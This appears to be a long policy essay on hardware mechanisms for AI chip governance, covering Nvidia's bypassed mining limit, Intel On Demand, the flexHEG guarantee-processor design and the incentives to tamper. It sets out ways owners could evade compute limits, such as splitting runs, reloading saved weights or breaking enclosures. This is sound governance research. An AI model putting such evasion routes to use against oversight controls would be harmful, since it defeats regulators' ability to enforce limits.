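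Intel lists six providers. Lenovo offered both ways to pay, HPE and phoenixNAP offered payment by use, and Supermicro, Variscale and Montage Technology offered one-time activation. HPCwire's list from the launch also includes H3C and Inspur. Several of these companies are Chinese, so some Chinese suppliers were willing to sell an American chip with a lock that the chipmaker controlled. But the lock covered only optional extras, and the fact that suppliers offered the product doesn't show that customers wanted it.

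### Why Intel's customers had little reason to attack the lock

A customer who knew the terms could buy the processor for the features that worked without a licence. Ronak Singhal, a senior fellow at Intel, told HPCwire that customers often don't know at first whether their software will use the accelerators, and that On Demand let them avoid paying for features they wouldn't use. Many customers had no software that could use the locked features, so they would have gained nothing from breaking the lock.

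Other customers had more to gain. Intel claimed that one accelerator, combined with the other improvements in the new chips, made a widely used database up to three times as fast as on the previous generation. But these customers could buy a licence, so breaking the lock would have saved them only the fee. A company would have had to weigh that saving against the cost of the attack and the risk of losing its supplier's support for servers its business relied on.

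Customers who disliked the terms could also buy from AMD, Intel's main rival, which did not charge separately for features on its chips. The usual complaint, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel quietly kills controversial 'pay as you go' chip licensing initiative*, was that Intel wanted people to pay again for circuits they already owned. Intel got the same reaction in 2010, when it charged $50 to unlock features on a Pentium processor. It soon withdrew that offer too, according to TechRadar's *Widely panned is an understatement*.

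Intel appears to have stopped offering On Demand. TechSpot reported in February 2026 that Intel had archived the public repository for the scheme's software on 10 November 2025 and no longer planned to develop it. Intel has also removed most of its documents on the scheme from its website, and HotHardware's *Intel Appears To Kill Pay-To-Unlock CPU Feature Model* finds no sign of it on current Xeon 6 processors. Intel seems to have made no formal announcement, so it's unclear whether owners of older processors can still buy licences. Tom's Hardware doubts that the scheme ever became popular.

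### Why one limit was broken and the other abandoned

| | Nvidia's mining limit | Intel On Demand |
|---|---|---|
| What the maker withheld | About half the speed of Ethereum mining | Optional features, mostly accelerators |
| What removal was worth | At least $2.50 a day per RTX 3060 in March 2021 | At most the licence fee |
| Who gained from removal | Every Ethereum miner with a limited card | Customers with software that used a locked feature |
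| Where the limit was | Mainly in the driver, with checks in the card's firmware and probably its chip | In the processor, which checked each licence |
| What the maker could change after sale | The driver, but owners could refuse updates | The features a processor offered, by issuing a licence |

Nvidia's limit was worth attacking because NiceHash had to develop its program only once, and every miner with a suitable card could then download it. The Cryptonomist quotes NiceHash's boast that it had unlocked computing power for "millions of people", which is advertising but gives some idea of the market it had in mind. NiceHash also had a commercial reason to do the work, since it wanted miners to choose its software over its competitors'.

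A key for one Intel processor did not work on another. Unlocking many processors without paying would have required a way to forge licences or a flaw that the processors shared. This should have made Intel's lock harder to defeat than a limit that depended mainly on a driver. But there's little sign that anyone tried seriously, so its survival is poor evidence that locks in silicon are strong. Someone might have found a flaw in Intel's lock too if the features had been worth $2.50 a day to every owner.

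Nvidia and Intel also differed in whether their customers had a reason to accept updates. Gamers install new drivers because new games run better with them, but miners had no such reason, and Nvidia couldn't force them to update. Intel's customers wanted each new licence because it gave them something. Owners of AI chips would also want each new operating licence, so a regulator could refuse to issue one until the owner had fixed a known firmware flaw. That wouldn't work on an owner who had already used the flaw to escape the lock.

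### Customers are not states

Longview Philanthropy, which funds research on chip governance, cites Nvidia's mining limit as a rule enforced by standard hardware security features, and argues that similar systems could verify how people use AI chips. The limit does show that a maker can sell a chip that slows down for one kind of work, but it is much less encouraging about security because it was bypassed.

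Longview borrows a scheme that divides possible attackers into three groups. *Minimal* adversaries, such as typical companies, aren't looking for ways to break rules. *Covert* adversaries will cheat but are very afraid of being caught, while *overt* adversaries, such as hostile states, may not care if they are caught. Most of Intel's customers were probably minimal adversaries. Miners behaved more like overt adversaries, though they lacked a state's resources, and NiceHash publicly announced its success.

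NiceHash could do this because removing the limit carried no legal penalty comparable to the one for breaking an export control. If it had, a company would find it far harder to advertise an unlocking program, and many owners would be afraid to use one. Nvidia's experience may therefore make restrictions look weaker than they would be under a law. But a state could develop its own method, keep it secret and also attack the chips physically. We therefore can't use the 15 months that Nvidia's limit lasted as an estimate for an AI chip, whose restrictions could last for more or less time.

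Neither product put a whole data centre at risk. Nvidia's cards kept running games, and Intel's processors kept running ordinary software whether or not the customer bought anything more. Neither company had to deliver renewals on time to keep its customers' chips working, so the two products provide no evidence about what happens when renewals are late.

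## One processor that can either record or block

*Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees*, or flexHEG, is a proposed addition to AI chips that could produce evidence or enforce restrictions. Depending on its firmware, a security processor next to the chip would either sign statements about what the chip has computed or stop the chip from computing more.

The idea comes from David Dalrymple, a researcher known as davidad. In August 2024, the memo *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* set out what such a device would have to do. Later that month, an interim report by Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketched a first design. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funding body, then commissioned three papers, which came out in April 2025.

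### The parts of the device

*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025) describes a guarantee processor, a general-purpose computer that sees the data and instructions passing to and from the AI chip. Its firmware contains the rules, and anyone with the right signatures can change them later. A secure enclosure surrounds the processor and the chip. If someone breaks in, a tamper response erases secrets or disables the chip.

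For the strongest guarantees, Petrie and Aarne put the guarantee processor on the only path into the chip, a position they call an *interlock*. The processor then doesn't have to rely on the GPU's own reports. It can record what goes in and out, repeat a random sample of the calculations and compare the results. To keep up with one of the 192 computing units on a Blackwell GPU, it would need about 0.5% (1/192) of the GPU's power.

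The interlock could be part of the GPU, but Petrie and Aarne see more promise in the network interface controller, the component that connects a server to the rest of the data centre. Several companies make these controllers, so a company other than Nvidia could build the interlock. Placing it there also reduces the computing power needed for encryption, which stops anyone from reading or altering data on the cables between enclosures. Encrypting everything an H100 exchanges with its memory would take about 11% of its computing power, compared with 3% for its fast links to nearby GPUs and 0.5% for the slower connection towards the wider network.

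Fine conductors run through the wall of the enclosure, and drilling through them changes their electrical properties. A battery keeps the sensors working when the power is off. The mildest response to a break-in is to erase the private key. Stronger responses ruin the chip, for instance with a surge from a capacitor. In the overview paper, *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), this system is separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

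IBM and Private Machines already sell small cryptographic devices with this kind of protection. AI chips are harder to enclose because they give off so much heat, up to 1,200 watts for Nvidia's B200. The wall has to let that heat out without leaving a gap for an attacker's tools.

### Counting operations across many chips

Suppose a rule forbids using more than $10^{26}$ operations to train a model. The guarantee processors need a total for the whole run, but simple addition would count some work twice. If chip A performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to chip B, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back, the true total is 3,000. If each chip kept a single running total, B would add A's 2,000 to its own 1,000 and report 3,000, and A would then add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000.

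Petrie and Aarne avoid this by having every processor keep a separate count for each chip:

1. The chip powers off and on to clear any old data, and its processor starts a new session with a count of zero.
2. The processor raises the chip's own count as the chip works.
3. When the chip sends data to another chip, the processor attaches its whole list of counts.
4. The receiving processor compares the two lists and keeps the higher count for each chip $j$: $F(j) = \max(F_{\text{own}}(j),\, F_{\text{received}}(j))$.
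5. The total behind any result is the sum of the list, $C = \sum_j F(j)$.

In the example, A's list ends with 2,000 for itself and 1,000 for B, which gives the right total. A list covering a million chips would take up only about 30 megabytes.

An owner could still try to cheat by stopping just below the limit, saving the weights and loading them into a new session as if they were ordinary data. To prevent this, the processor hashes all data that comes in from outside. An auditor then either vouches for the data or confirms having seen the same hash at least, for example, three months earlier. An owner who wanted $10^{27}$ operations would need ten runs with nine waits between them, or 27 months of waiting. (Petrie and Aarne count ten waits and get 30 months.)

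### The same limit in both settings

In the recording setting, the finished model comes with a signed receipt. The processors can reduce the detailed counts to a single claim, such as "fewer than $10^{26}$ operations", so a regulator learns nothing else about the run. Unlike in Shavit's scheme, no inspector has to replay the run. If the run took $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations, the owner can't get that receipt but still has the model, and the chips keep running.

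A receipt for one model doesn't show that the owner has no larger one. To show that, the owner needs receipts for everything its chips did, including idle time, and the receipts must add up to the chips' full capacity. Petrie and colleagues call this *compute accounting*. If a data centre could have performed $5 \times 10^{26}$ operations in a year and its receipts cover only $3.5 \times 10^{26}$, the gap is large enough to hide a forbidden run.

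In the blocking setting, the processors keep the same lists but enforce a limit on the total themselves. If combining two intermediate results would take the total past $10^{26}$, the interlock blocks the operation and the run stops without anyone outside reading a report. The 2024 interim report by Petrie and colleagues adds that trusted developers could hold licences for a higher limit.

A counting error does more harm when the processor blocks than when it only records. The lists may overstate the training because they include every operation that could have influenced a result. For example, if a chip does unrelated work and then joins a training run without restarting, the total includes the earlier work. The owner can explain an inflated receipt to the regulator, but a stopped run has to wait until someone allows it to continue.

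Neither setting covers what happens outside the enclosures, so an owner could move a model's weights to ordinary chips and train it further there. Petrie and colleagues doubt that this would improve the model more than a tenfold increase in training compute would, and they suggest setting the limit cautiously to allow for it. It is harder to stop an owner from building a large system out of several smaller models, each under the limit, because the processor can't easily distinguish a complete model from part of a larger system.

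### Why block at all

The main argument for blocking is that it stops a violation before it happens. The 2024 memo points out that ordinary law relies on penalties after the fact, which may be useless if the violation causes a catastrophe. The interim report adds that a violation could leave nobody able to punish the offender. Some groups also don't fear punishment, and the overview gives terrorists as an example.

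The memo also argues that if a government suspects a competitor can break a safety rule, it has a reason to break the rule first. The memo therefore says that every major player should be confident that no one is technically able to break the rule.

The timing argument is good, because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run within days or weeks. An interlock would stop the run at once. A regulator could ask for receipts during the run and get some warning, but would then have to intervene quickly, possibly in a country that doesn't want the run to stop.

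The argument about rivalry depends on much more secure hardware. The memo says there must be "no technically viable means to bypass the check" without destroying the device, even through highly sophisticated tampering.

### The security that blocking needs

No known enclosure meets that standard. In August 2024 Petrie and colleagues wrote that it was unclear whether states could break the best enclosures. By April 2025 Petrie and Aarne thought states probably could, though the cost per chip was hard to estimate.

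A weak enclosure matters less for recording, where tamper evidence is enough as long as inspectors can visit. Blocking has to keep working even if the owner no longer cares about getting caught. Such an owner can open the enclosures, disable the guarantee processors and have a data centre full of unrestricted chips. To prevent this, the enclosure has to ruin the chip before the attacker can disable its guarantee processor.

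A response that ruins chips also puts honest owners at risk. If the sensors gave one false alarm a year for every thousand chips, an owner with 100,000 chips would lose 100 of them each year. If the response only erased a signing key, someone could presumably inspect the chip and give it a new key.

A lock that is expensive to break would still stop most companies and terrorist groups and would slow down a state. But it can't give rival states the certainty the memo calls for, so they would also need inspections. The memo's goal was for flexHEG to make inspections and chip registers unnecessary, but the overview concludes that early versions will probably need occasional inspections, and that inspectors will need a register to find the chips.

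The overview also gives a reason to think that states could manage with recording alone. Its authors model a treaty as a game in which each state can comply or secretly race ahead. They find the treaty stable if three conditions hold: quick detection keeps a cheat's chance of winning the race to 75% or less, racing carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe, and winning is worth less than about 1.5 times as much as the treaty. A simplified calculation shows how these numbers fit together. If the treaty is worth 1, winning is worth 1.5, and losing or catastrophe is worth 0, then cheating is worth

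$$0.9 \times 0.75 \times 1.5 \approx 1.01,$$

or almost exactly as much as complying. If faster detection cut the chance of winning to 50%, cheating would be worth only 0.68. These values are assumptions, and a government that badly wanted to win might put a much higher value on winning.

The case for blocking is therefore strongest against groups that no treaty can deter. These groups are also less able than states to break the enclosure, so the blocking mechanism doesn't have to be perfect.

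### When an update turns a recorder into a lock

A guarantee processor on an interlock ships with the physical ability to block the chip, even if its firmware only records, so a firmware update could make it start blocking.

That can happen against the owner's wishes only if the owner cannot refuse the update. For a device that only records, Petrie and Aarne consider voluntary updates good enough. Each receipt shows which version of the rules it follows, so a regulator can reject receipts from a version it no longer accepts. An owner who keeps the old firmware can still run the chip.

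Blocking needs forced updates, because an owner could otherwise avoid a stricter limit by not installing the update that contains it. Petrie and Aarne propose forcing updates with an expiring licence that specifies the oldest firmware version allowed. The interim report suggests that a device might need an update every three months.

A device with forced updates is a restricting mechanism even if its firmware has only ever recorded, because the chip stops if the owner refuses the next version, and that version could contain any rule the signers have approved. Without forced updates, the device remains a recorder until its owner agrees to change it. A government or chipmaker could still press the owner to install new firmware, but the owner would know about the change. The two classes therefore remain distinct, but buyers have to ask both what the chip's firmware does today and whether the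 chip will keep running if they refuse every future update.

A recorder that is physically unable to block would make buyers more certain that it won't be used to restrict their chips. Petrie and Aarne describe add-on devices that measure a chip's power use or read its memory through a spare slot. Because these devices can only take measurements, they can't hold up the chip's data, but a skilled attacker may be able to feed them false readings. An interlock gets better evidence because the chip's data has to pass through it, which also allows it to block that data. Buyers who want hardware that can't block would have to accept somewhat less reliable records.

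### Who approves the updates

The guarantee processor accepts new firmware only if at least $k$ of $n$ approved parties have signed it. Choosing $k$ involves much the same trade-off as for licences, but an update can also change the approval process. If five of seven governments must sign, any five could approve firmware that removes the other two as approved parties. Petrie and Aarne suggest requiring more signatures for bigger changes. A simple majority might be able to adjust the compute limit within a set range, while replacing the whole system would take a larger majority.

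Dalrymple's original plan had a stronger safeguard, in which the first set of rules would restrict what later rules could contain. For example, no update could ever make a chip report to an authority. According to the overview, this is most likely infeasible, at least in early versions. It would need a permanent layer of firmware with no mistakes, and definitions of terms such as "backdoor" and "kill switch" that a machine could apply. The governments that set the rules might also refuse to limit their own power.

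Another option is a *baseline ruleset*, a permanent set of basic permissions that owners could fall back on. It might let chips run in small clusters whatever the signers decide. But nobody could force owners to install a fix, so a flaw in the baseline would give them a lasting way around every later rule.

Owners could also restrict themselves by locking their chips to a rule for a fixed period and letting others verify that they can't undo the lock. The overview calls this a *binding commitment*. Two rival states could each commit for six months on condition that the other did the same. If they agreed to renew well before the six months ended, one side's failure to renew would give the other some warning.

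### What an owner could check

In the February talk *flexHEG*, Dalrymple (2025) makes the owner's trust part of the definition of the device, which must not help anyone violate the owner's confidentiality or integrity. According to the talk's summary, the device must also have no covert surveillance channels.

If the firmware were open source, the owner could read the code, compile it and check that the result matches the signed update before installing it. If the code contained no instruction to block the chip and no expiry date, the owner would have good evidence that this version only records.

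The circuits are harder to check. Inspecting a random sample of finished processors, as Petrie proposes for licensed chips, would show whether the factory followed the published design, but the design itself might contain a deliberate weakness. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, mention two American encryption standards in which people have suspected the National Security Agency of planting subtle flaws. Aarne and Petrie suggest that rival countries design the device together and justify every choice to one another.

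If the countries can't cooperate that closely, each bloc could supply its own guarantee processor, and the device would lock down whenever the two gave different outputs. Neither bloc could then easily use a hidden backdoor, but either could stop the chip by making its own processor give a wrong output, even if the device was meant only to record. Petrie and Aarne's version uses three processors and a majority vote, so one faulty processor couldn't stop the chip.

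Even a perfect, open guarantee processor would leave the rest of the GPU unchecked. Nvidia's GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors each, and the designs of such processors are generally secret. One of them could contain a lock that the guarantee processor would not detect. An owner could therefore get good evidence that the guarantee processor only records, but not that the whole chip cannot block.

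### The state of the work

FlexHEG began as a plan for enforcement without reporting. In Dalrymple's original version, the device would apply the rules by itself, and no authority would need to know who owned it or where it was. This would protect privacy because a device that prevented violations would not need to report them. But the design works only if the device can determine compliance without outside help, and the overview expresses doubt that it can. For instance, a chip can't determine whether someone looking for flaws in a computer system plans to repair or exploit them.

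The overview reaches nearly the opposite conclusion, that the best way to protect owners' privacy is probably to use flexHEG only for verification, perhaps with binding commitments, and to leave out forced updates. *Faster AI Diffusion Through Hardware-Based Verification*, from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, also emphasises verification and argues that it could let the United States export AI chips more widely.

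The 2024 memo set a goal of convincing prototypes by the end of 2025. According to the interim report, work had already begun on a proof of concept made from off-the-shelf parts for less than $5,000 a unit, though it was not meant to meet the full security requirements. An early prototype was demonstrated in November 2024, the same month that the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute provided about $4 million for flexHEG projects. Petrie and Aarne mention a prototype that relies on detailed power measurements, which falls far short of an interlock inside a sealed enclosure.

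Petrie and Aarne estimate that a working system would cost $10 million to $100 million. Their estimates for the separate parts add up to roughly 50 to 90 person-years, not counting the work of combining them. The plan gives priority to a tamper-evident enclosure, so it would produce a recorder first. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, deployment could take two to four years. If chipmakers have to build them into new designs, the new chips could take 3.7 to 7.9 years to replace the old ones in frontier AI development.

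Petrie and Aarne wanted flexHEG ready for large data centres by 2027. By early 2026 the work appeared to have stalled, with no active flexHEG projects, although start-ups such as Tamper Sec were still developing physical protection for existing servers. By Petrie and Aarne's estimate, a full effort that began in 2027 would reach data centres in 2029 at the earliest.

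## Which governance goals each class can serve

A guarantee processor can record activity or block it, so whoever orders one has to decide which function their goal requires. Lennart Heim, a compute governance researcher, recommends identifying the threat first, then deciding how much assurance it requires, and only then choosing a mechanism.

In the Malaysian case, the threat is a trader who resells chips for profit. An export authority can tolerate some error if it notices most large losses in time to investigate, and timed replies could probably achieve that. If the threat is a state that secretly trains a forbidden model, missing a single run could defeat the rule. Even accurate timed replies don't help much with that, because the chips may never leave their declared building.

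Heim also points out that no mechanism separates good AI from bad AI. A chip does much the same arithmetic whether the finished model will help design vaccines or weapons. A mechanism can check a stand-in for danger, such as the chip's location or the number of operations, but people have to choose the stand-in and decide what the result means.

| Goal | What a record achieves | What a restriction adds | Who must act on the record |
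|---|---|---|---|
| Detect and deter diversion | Shows that a chip has left its declared site or stopped answering | Makes a smuggled chip worth less | The exporter and BIS |
| Deny use of a diverted chip | Identifies the chip to block | Stops or slows the chip | Whoever issues licences, unless the chip checks its own location |
| Check declared computation against a legal threshold | Gives a total that doesn't rest on the developer's word | Very little | The regulator that applies the threshold |
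| Cap or pause training | Warns that a run is near or past the limit | Stops the run without waiting for an order | A government that can order the run stopped |
| Show a rival state that a treaty is kept | Gives the rival evidence it can check | Makes a sudden breach harder | Inspectors, and governments willing to respond |
| Earn easier export terms | Shows that the owner met the conditions | Rules out some uses in advance | BIS, which sets the terms |

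### Diverted chips

BIS relies heavily on the Entity List, a roster of banned buyers that exporters check before a sale. According to CNAS, a smuggler can set up a shell company in hours or days for a few thousand dollars, while investigators may need years to expose it and add it to the list. A location record could shorten that delay, because when chips stop responding to location checks, investigators can go straight to the last known buyer. The record is useful even if nobody recovers the chips because, as CNAS notes, it would show which countries and companies resell chips to China, so BIS could tighten controls on them instead of on everyone.

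A restriction adds little to detection but can add a lot to deterrence. A record might deter resellers and data centres, which have businesses to lose, but not short-lived shell companies. A chip that won't work in China is less attractive to smuggle.

Only a restriction can block the use of a chip that has already been diverted, and it often needs evidence of the diversion to do so. An issuer that doesn't know a chip has changed hands may keep renewing its licence. O'Gara and colleagues combine the two functions, using location attestation to find chips and a deactivation mechanism to disable those in countries under export controls.

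*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026) also combines the two classes, under the heading of location tracking. It proposes that new chips should have to attest to their location to function, which is a restriction. It argues that a mechanism the owner can switch off can't show that a chip isn't in use somewhere unauthorised. This is a good reason to make attestation a condition of functioning if the goal is to deny use. It matters less for detection, because a missing report from a chip that has to report is itself a warning.

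### Declared computation

Mechanisms that produce evidence suit laws that attach duties to large training runs without banning them. The EU's threshold of $10^{25}$ operations triggers duties to assess and reduce risks and to report serious incidents. A chip that halted training at that threshold would enforce a rule that the law doesn't contain. A US executive order of 2023, revoked in January 2025, similarly required developers to report runs above $10^{26}$ operations.

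The regulator still has to decide which operations to count. Ansari cites several loopholes that Pistillo and Villalobos identified. For example, a developer could train a large "teacher" model above the threshold, never release it, and use it to train a smaller product that stays below the threshold. Complete chip records would reveal the teacher's training run, but the loophole would remain unless the law counted the teacher's operations towards the product's total.

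A developer could also split a training run among cloud companies. Ansari cites a RAND analysis that found that training BLOOM, a language model that required about $5.8 \times 10^{23}$ operations, could in theory appear as 58 separate runs of $10^{22}$ operations each. Each company's records could be accurate and still show nothing unusual. The regulator, or someone acting for it, would have to combine the records and ask why 58 customers were doing such similar work.

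### Caps and pauses

Mechanisms that produce evidence can support a cap on long training runs. Mechanisms that enforce restrictions are more useful for short runs, and in places where a government can't count on anyone to obey an order.

Barnett explains why it matters to stop a training run before it finishes. A frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs to train but only a few to run. The weights of the leading open models take up about a terabyte, so they are easy to copy, and nobody has a reliable way to prove that every copy is gone. Once a dangerous model exists, a government has to watch far smaller groups of chips.

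Barnett's own plan bans training above a set amount of computation but lets people keep using existing models. All but small clusters would move into monitored data centres, where the monitoring would have to distinguish training from running a finished model. If governments didn't trust the monitoring to do this, they could demand full access to the workloads or, as a last resort, switch the chips off and let a rival's inspectors confirm that the power was off.

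This fallback needs no restriction inside the chip. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the operator of a monitored facility can cut the power to all its chips from a single point. So an on-chip restriction is most valuable where nobody can reach the power switch, or where a government wants to stop training but keep useful AI services running. A basic operating licence can't stop training selectively.

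*Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance* (2026) criticises existing proposals for only switching chips on or off, and argues for a chip that normally runs AI at full speed but can be slowed by degrees. A gradual slowdown would do less harm to an honest owner who was restricted by mistake, though someone would still have to decide when to apply it.

### Treaties between rivals

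O'Gara and colleagues argue that verifiable assurance can reduce the pressure on rivals to cheat first. Mechanisms that produce evidence provide this assurance more directly than mechanisms that enforce restrictions. If a state announces that its chips can't exceed a limit, its rival will want proof that the restriction is present and works. With that proof, the restriction may give stronger assurance than evidence alone, because it also limits what the state can do later.

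*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* says that parties to international agreements, among others, could rely on chips' attestations about "who is running what, where, and how much" if the hardware is trusted. That condition is hard to meet when one side's companies designed the chips.

Most treaty proposals don't rely on the chips alone. Of the eight that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven included on-site inspectors, four included cryptographic proof of training, four included kill switches and three included offline licensing. Barnett cites the START treaties as a precedent for intrusive inspections, since the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections at nuclear sites despite deep mistrust.

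The record also has to lead to a response. Barnett writes that states must believe violations will be both detected and punished, by military force in extreme cases. Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis covers detection but not the response. Barnett expects that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI development would probably also enforce the treaty. That is more plausible for trade sanctions than for an attack on a nuclear-armed rival. A restriction could give governments time to agree on a response, but they would still need one if the rival found a way around it.

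### Easier export terms

In this case, the chip's owner wants the record to exist. CNAS recommends that the Commerce Department define a set of security and governance features and promise that new export restrictions won't apply to chips that have them. This would give chipmakers a commercial reason to develop the features. It depends on the department saying in advance how a good record will affect a company's treatment, because a company has little reason to pay for evidence that may make no difference.

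BIS has shown some interest in chip mechanisms, mainly those that enforce restrictions. In October 2023 it asked for proposals to exempt chips with hardware features that could "limit training" of large models with worrying capabilities. A chip that only reported such training would not have met that description.

O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might worry less about where chips go if they could reliably monitor how people use them. But they think governments might need extremely high confidence to roll back existing controls. They consider it more realistic for hardware mechanisms to keep the controls from spreading to more countries. A Malaysian data centre might thus keep its access to chips by showing that its chips hadn't moved. A buyer in China would probably have to accept a restriction in addition to providing evidence, if BIS agreed to the sale at all.

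A record could also help developers prove claims about their models. According to IFP, an outside evaluation can require a developer to hand over the model itself, its most valuable asset. Without that access, the evaluator can't be confident that a result came from the model in question, or that nobody altered the model later. Hardware could tie the result to a particular set of weights without revealing them. An export authority could then accept the result as a condition of sale, provided it had decided which results were good enough.

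### How ready the mechanisms are

Ansari rated twenty mechanisms on a four-point scale adapted from technology readiness levels, which engineers use to describe how close an invention is to practical use. "Currently deployable" mechanisms already exist as working prototypes or production systems. "Near-term" mechanisms need engineering but no fundamental research. Mechanisms that "require R&D" are plausible but lack working prototypes, and there is no clear way to build "speculative" ones.

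Ansari based each rating on the most advanced version in the public literature and chose the more cautious assessment where sources disagreed. The ratings are one researcher's judgement, with no expert panel or independent review, and secret work by chipmakers or intelligence agencies could be further ahead. In the table below, rows show Ansari's ratings and columns show what the chip does. Some mechanisms appear more than once because Ansari rated their versions separately.

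| Ansari's rating | The chip reports | The chip restricts | The work happens outside the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | None | None | Cloud billing records; workload classification; power metering; trade data; on-site inspection; suspension of cloud accounts; export controls; legal reporting duties |
| Near-term | Location checks in software; attestation built on existing secure hardware | None | Workload classification that resists evasion; customer identity checks; chip registries; limits on cluster size; controls on chipmaking equipment |
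| Requires R&D | Operation counts; workload attestation; training records; signed claims from an added processor | Licences enforced in hardware; off-switches; remote slowdown or shutdown | None |
| Speculative | None | Limits on links between chips; training runs that need several parties' signatures | None |

Three of the deployable mechanisms come from Ansari's "enforcement" group: suspending cloud accounts, controlling exports and requiring developers to register or report large runs. All three are administrative measures carried out by a company, a customs service or a regulator, not by the chip. A reader who saw only that some enforcement was "currently deployable" could wrongly conclude that chips can already enforce restrictions themselves.

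The only near-term on-chip mechanisms are ones that report evidence, mainly location checks and basic attestation. Most of the more ambitious reporting mechanisms, including operation counts and training records, still need research, and every restriction mechanism either needs research or is speculative. The throttling paper also describes enforcement mechanisms as largely policy proposals, but it takes this from earlier feasibility surveys, so it isn't independent confirmation.

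Some of the ratings may be out of date. Ansari published them in April 2026, a month before Nvidia made Fleet Intelligence generally available and before multi-GPU attestation on Blackwell systems was described. Both developments concern reporting, so accounting for them would widen reporting's lead in the ratings.

Ansari then matched the mechanisms to four governance scenarios:

- *Domestic regulation* can mostly use what cloud companies already have, such as billing records and account controls, along with identity checks and legal reporting.
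- *Agreements between two states* need evidence that doesn't depend on full trust, such as location checks and remote attestation, combined with export and supply-chain controls. Remote shutdown would also suit them technically, if the two sides could share control of it.
- *A multilateral treaty with its own inspectorate* needs operation counts, proof of training, signed claims from an added processor, and off-switches, as well as inspections and supply-chain controls.
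- *Industry self-regulation* is limited to what a company can adopt by itself, such as keeping usage records, attesting to its workloads or suspending customers.

Ansari's main finding is that the mechanisms most needed for a treaty are the least mature. Ansari therefore argues that legislators should fund the research first and not write rules as if those mechanisms already existed.

The finding is sound for on-chip mechanisms, but it doesn't show that a treaty has to wait for them, because on-site inspection is important to a treaty and can be deployed now. For monitored facilities, Koopmanschap and Barten describe a regime that combines inspectors, cameras and outside measurements with on-chip mechanisms and reruns of declared work. They expect it to be sufficient, but in the worst case it relies on shutting down the whole facility. They leave open whether outside measurements could cover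 every chip that lacks built-in security, and they don't consider how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement. A treaty could therefore start before the on-chip mechanisms are ready. However, governments might have to switch off chips whose work they couldn't check, including those running useful AI services, and this could decide whether they sign.

### What neither class can reach

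A new chip feature doesn't affect chips already sold without it unless their owners install a suitable update. Koopmanschap and Barten cite the research group Epoch AI, which counted 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide and could trace 15.7 million of them to the company that owns them. Epoch attributed about 1.1 million of the rest to China. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace many of the others but would still leave about a million unaccounted for.

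Large groups of hidden chips are easier to find than small ones. Koopmanschap and Barten tested a program that looks for data centres in satellite images. It found every site in the sample that drew more than 10 megawatts, roughly the demand of 10,000 H100s, but missed all four smaller ones. The cooling equipment for 1,000 H100s looks like that of a hospital or supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre container.

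Those smaller sites could still break a strict rule. At 40% of top speed, 10,000 H100s would reach the EU's threshold in about 29 days. One of the eight treaty proposals sets its ban at $10^{24}$ operations, which 1,000 H100s would reach in the same time. If those chips have neither kind of mechanism, intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and people who study sales records would have to find them.

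Chips from other makers pose a similar problem. The Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced processors, and three firms make the fast memory they need, so a few governments could currently require a feature in nearly every new AI chip. China is trying to end its dependence on these suppliers. Ansari found that some assessments put Chinese chipmaking generations behind in key areas, while others put some Chinese chips close to recent Western designs. CNAS worries that broad export controls give foreign firms a reason to stop using American suppliers. A compulsory lock would probably strengthen that reason more than compulsory reporting would, because a chip that can be made to stop working is a greater risk to its buyer.

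Gains in training efficiency weaken any rule based on counting operations, whether the chip reports the count or enforces a limit. Barnett cites estimates that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. If a model needs $C_0$ operations now and the yearly factor is $g$, an equally able model will need

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{g^t}$$

operations after $t$ years. A model that takes $10^{26}$ operations today would take about $1.1 \times 10^{25}$ in two years at the slow rate and $2.8 \times 10^{22}$ at the fast one. A cluster of 1,000 H100s at 40% of top speed would need about 320 days for the first and 19 hours for the second.

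Governments could keep lowering the threshold, but they would then have to inspect more chips or restrict more ordinary users. Developers can also make a finished model more capable by letting it compute for longer on each task, which doesn't add to its training compute. Barnett expects compute-based rules to stop working at some point, for instance if a single consumer graphics card could train a dangerous model. Barnett thinks governments would probably also have to restrict some research to hold AI development back for more than a few months, and proposes interviewing researchers regularly about their work.

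## Who gains from tampering and how each class can mislead

A mechanism that suits its goal can still fail if someone has a good reason to tamper with it. A violator tampers with a report to escape a penalty, while an owner tampers with a lock to regain use of a chip. Two simple models show how strong each incentive might be. The amounts and percentages in this section are illustrative unless they come from a named source.

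### When tampering pays

Game theorists have studied a similar problem since the 1960s, when they began to model arms control. In an *inspection game*, an inspector with limited resources faces someone who would gain by breaking a rule. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) treats inspection as a statistical test in which the inspected party can manipulate the data.

In the basic game in *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013), a violator who escapes keeps a gain $l$, and one whom the inspector catches pays a fine $f$. If $p$ is the overall chance of getting caught and complying is worth nothing, breaking the rule is worth

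$$(1-p)\,l - p f = l - p\,(l+f).$$

With a gain of $1 million and a fine of $4 million, breaking the rule pays only if $p$ is below 20%.

Suppose a chip's reports put $p$ at 80%, and tampering with them would lower it to $p' = 10\%$. Someone who will break the rule in any case tampers if the expected penalty avoided exceeds the cost of tampering, $c$:

$$(p - p')(l+f) > c .$$

The left side is 0.7 × $5 million, or $3.5 million, counting the lost gain as part of the penalty. But someone still deciding whether to commit the violation can also comply. With tampering, the violation is worth only $0.5 million before the cost of tampering, so any tampering cost above $0.5 million makes complying the better choice.

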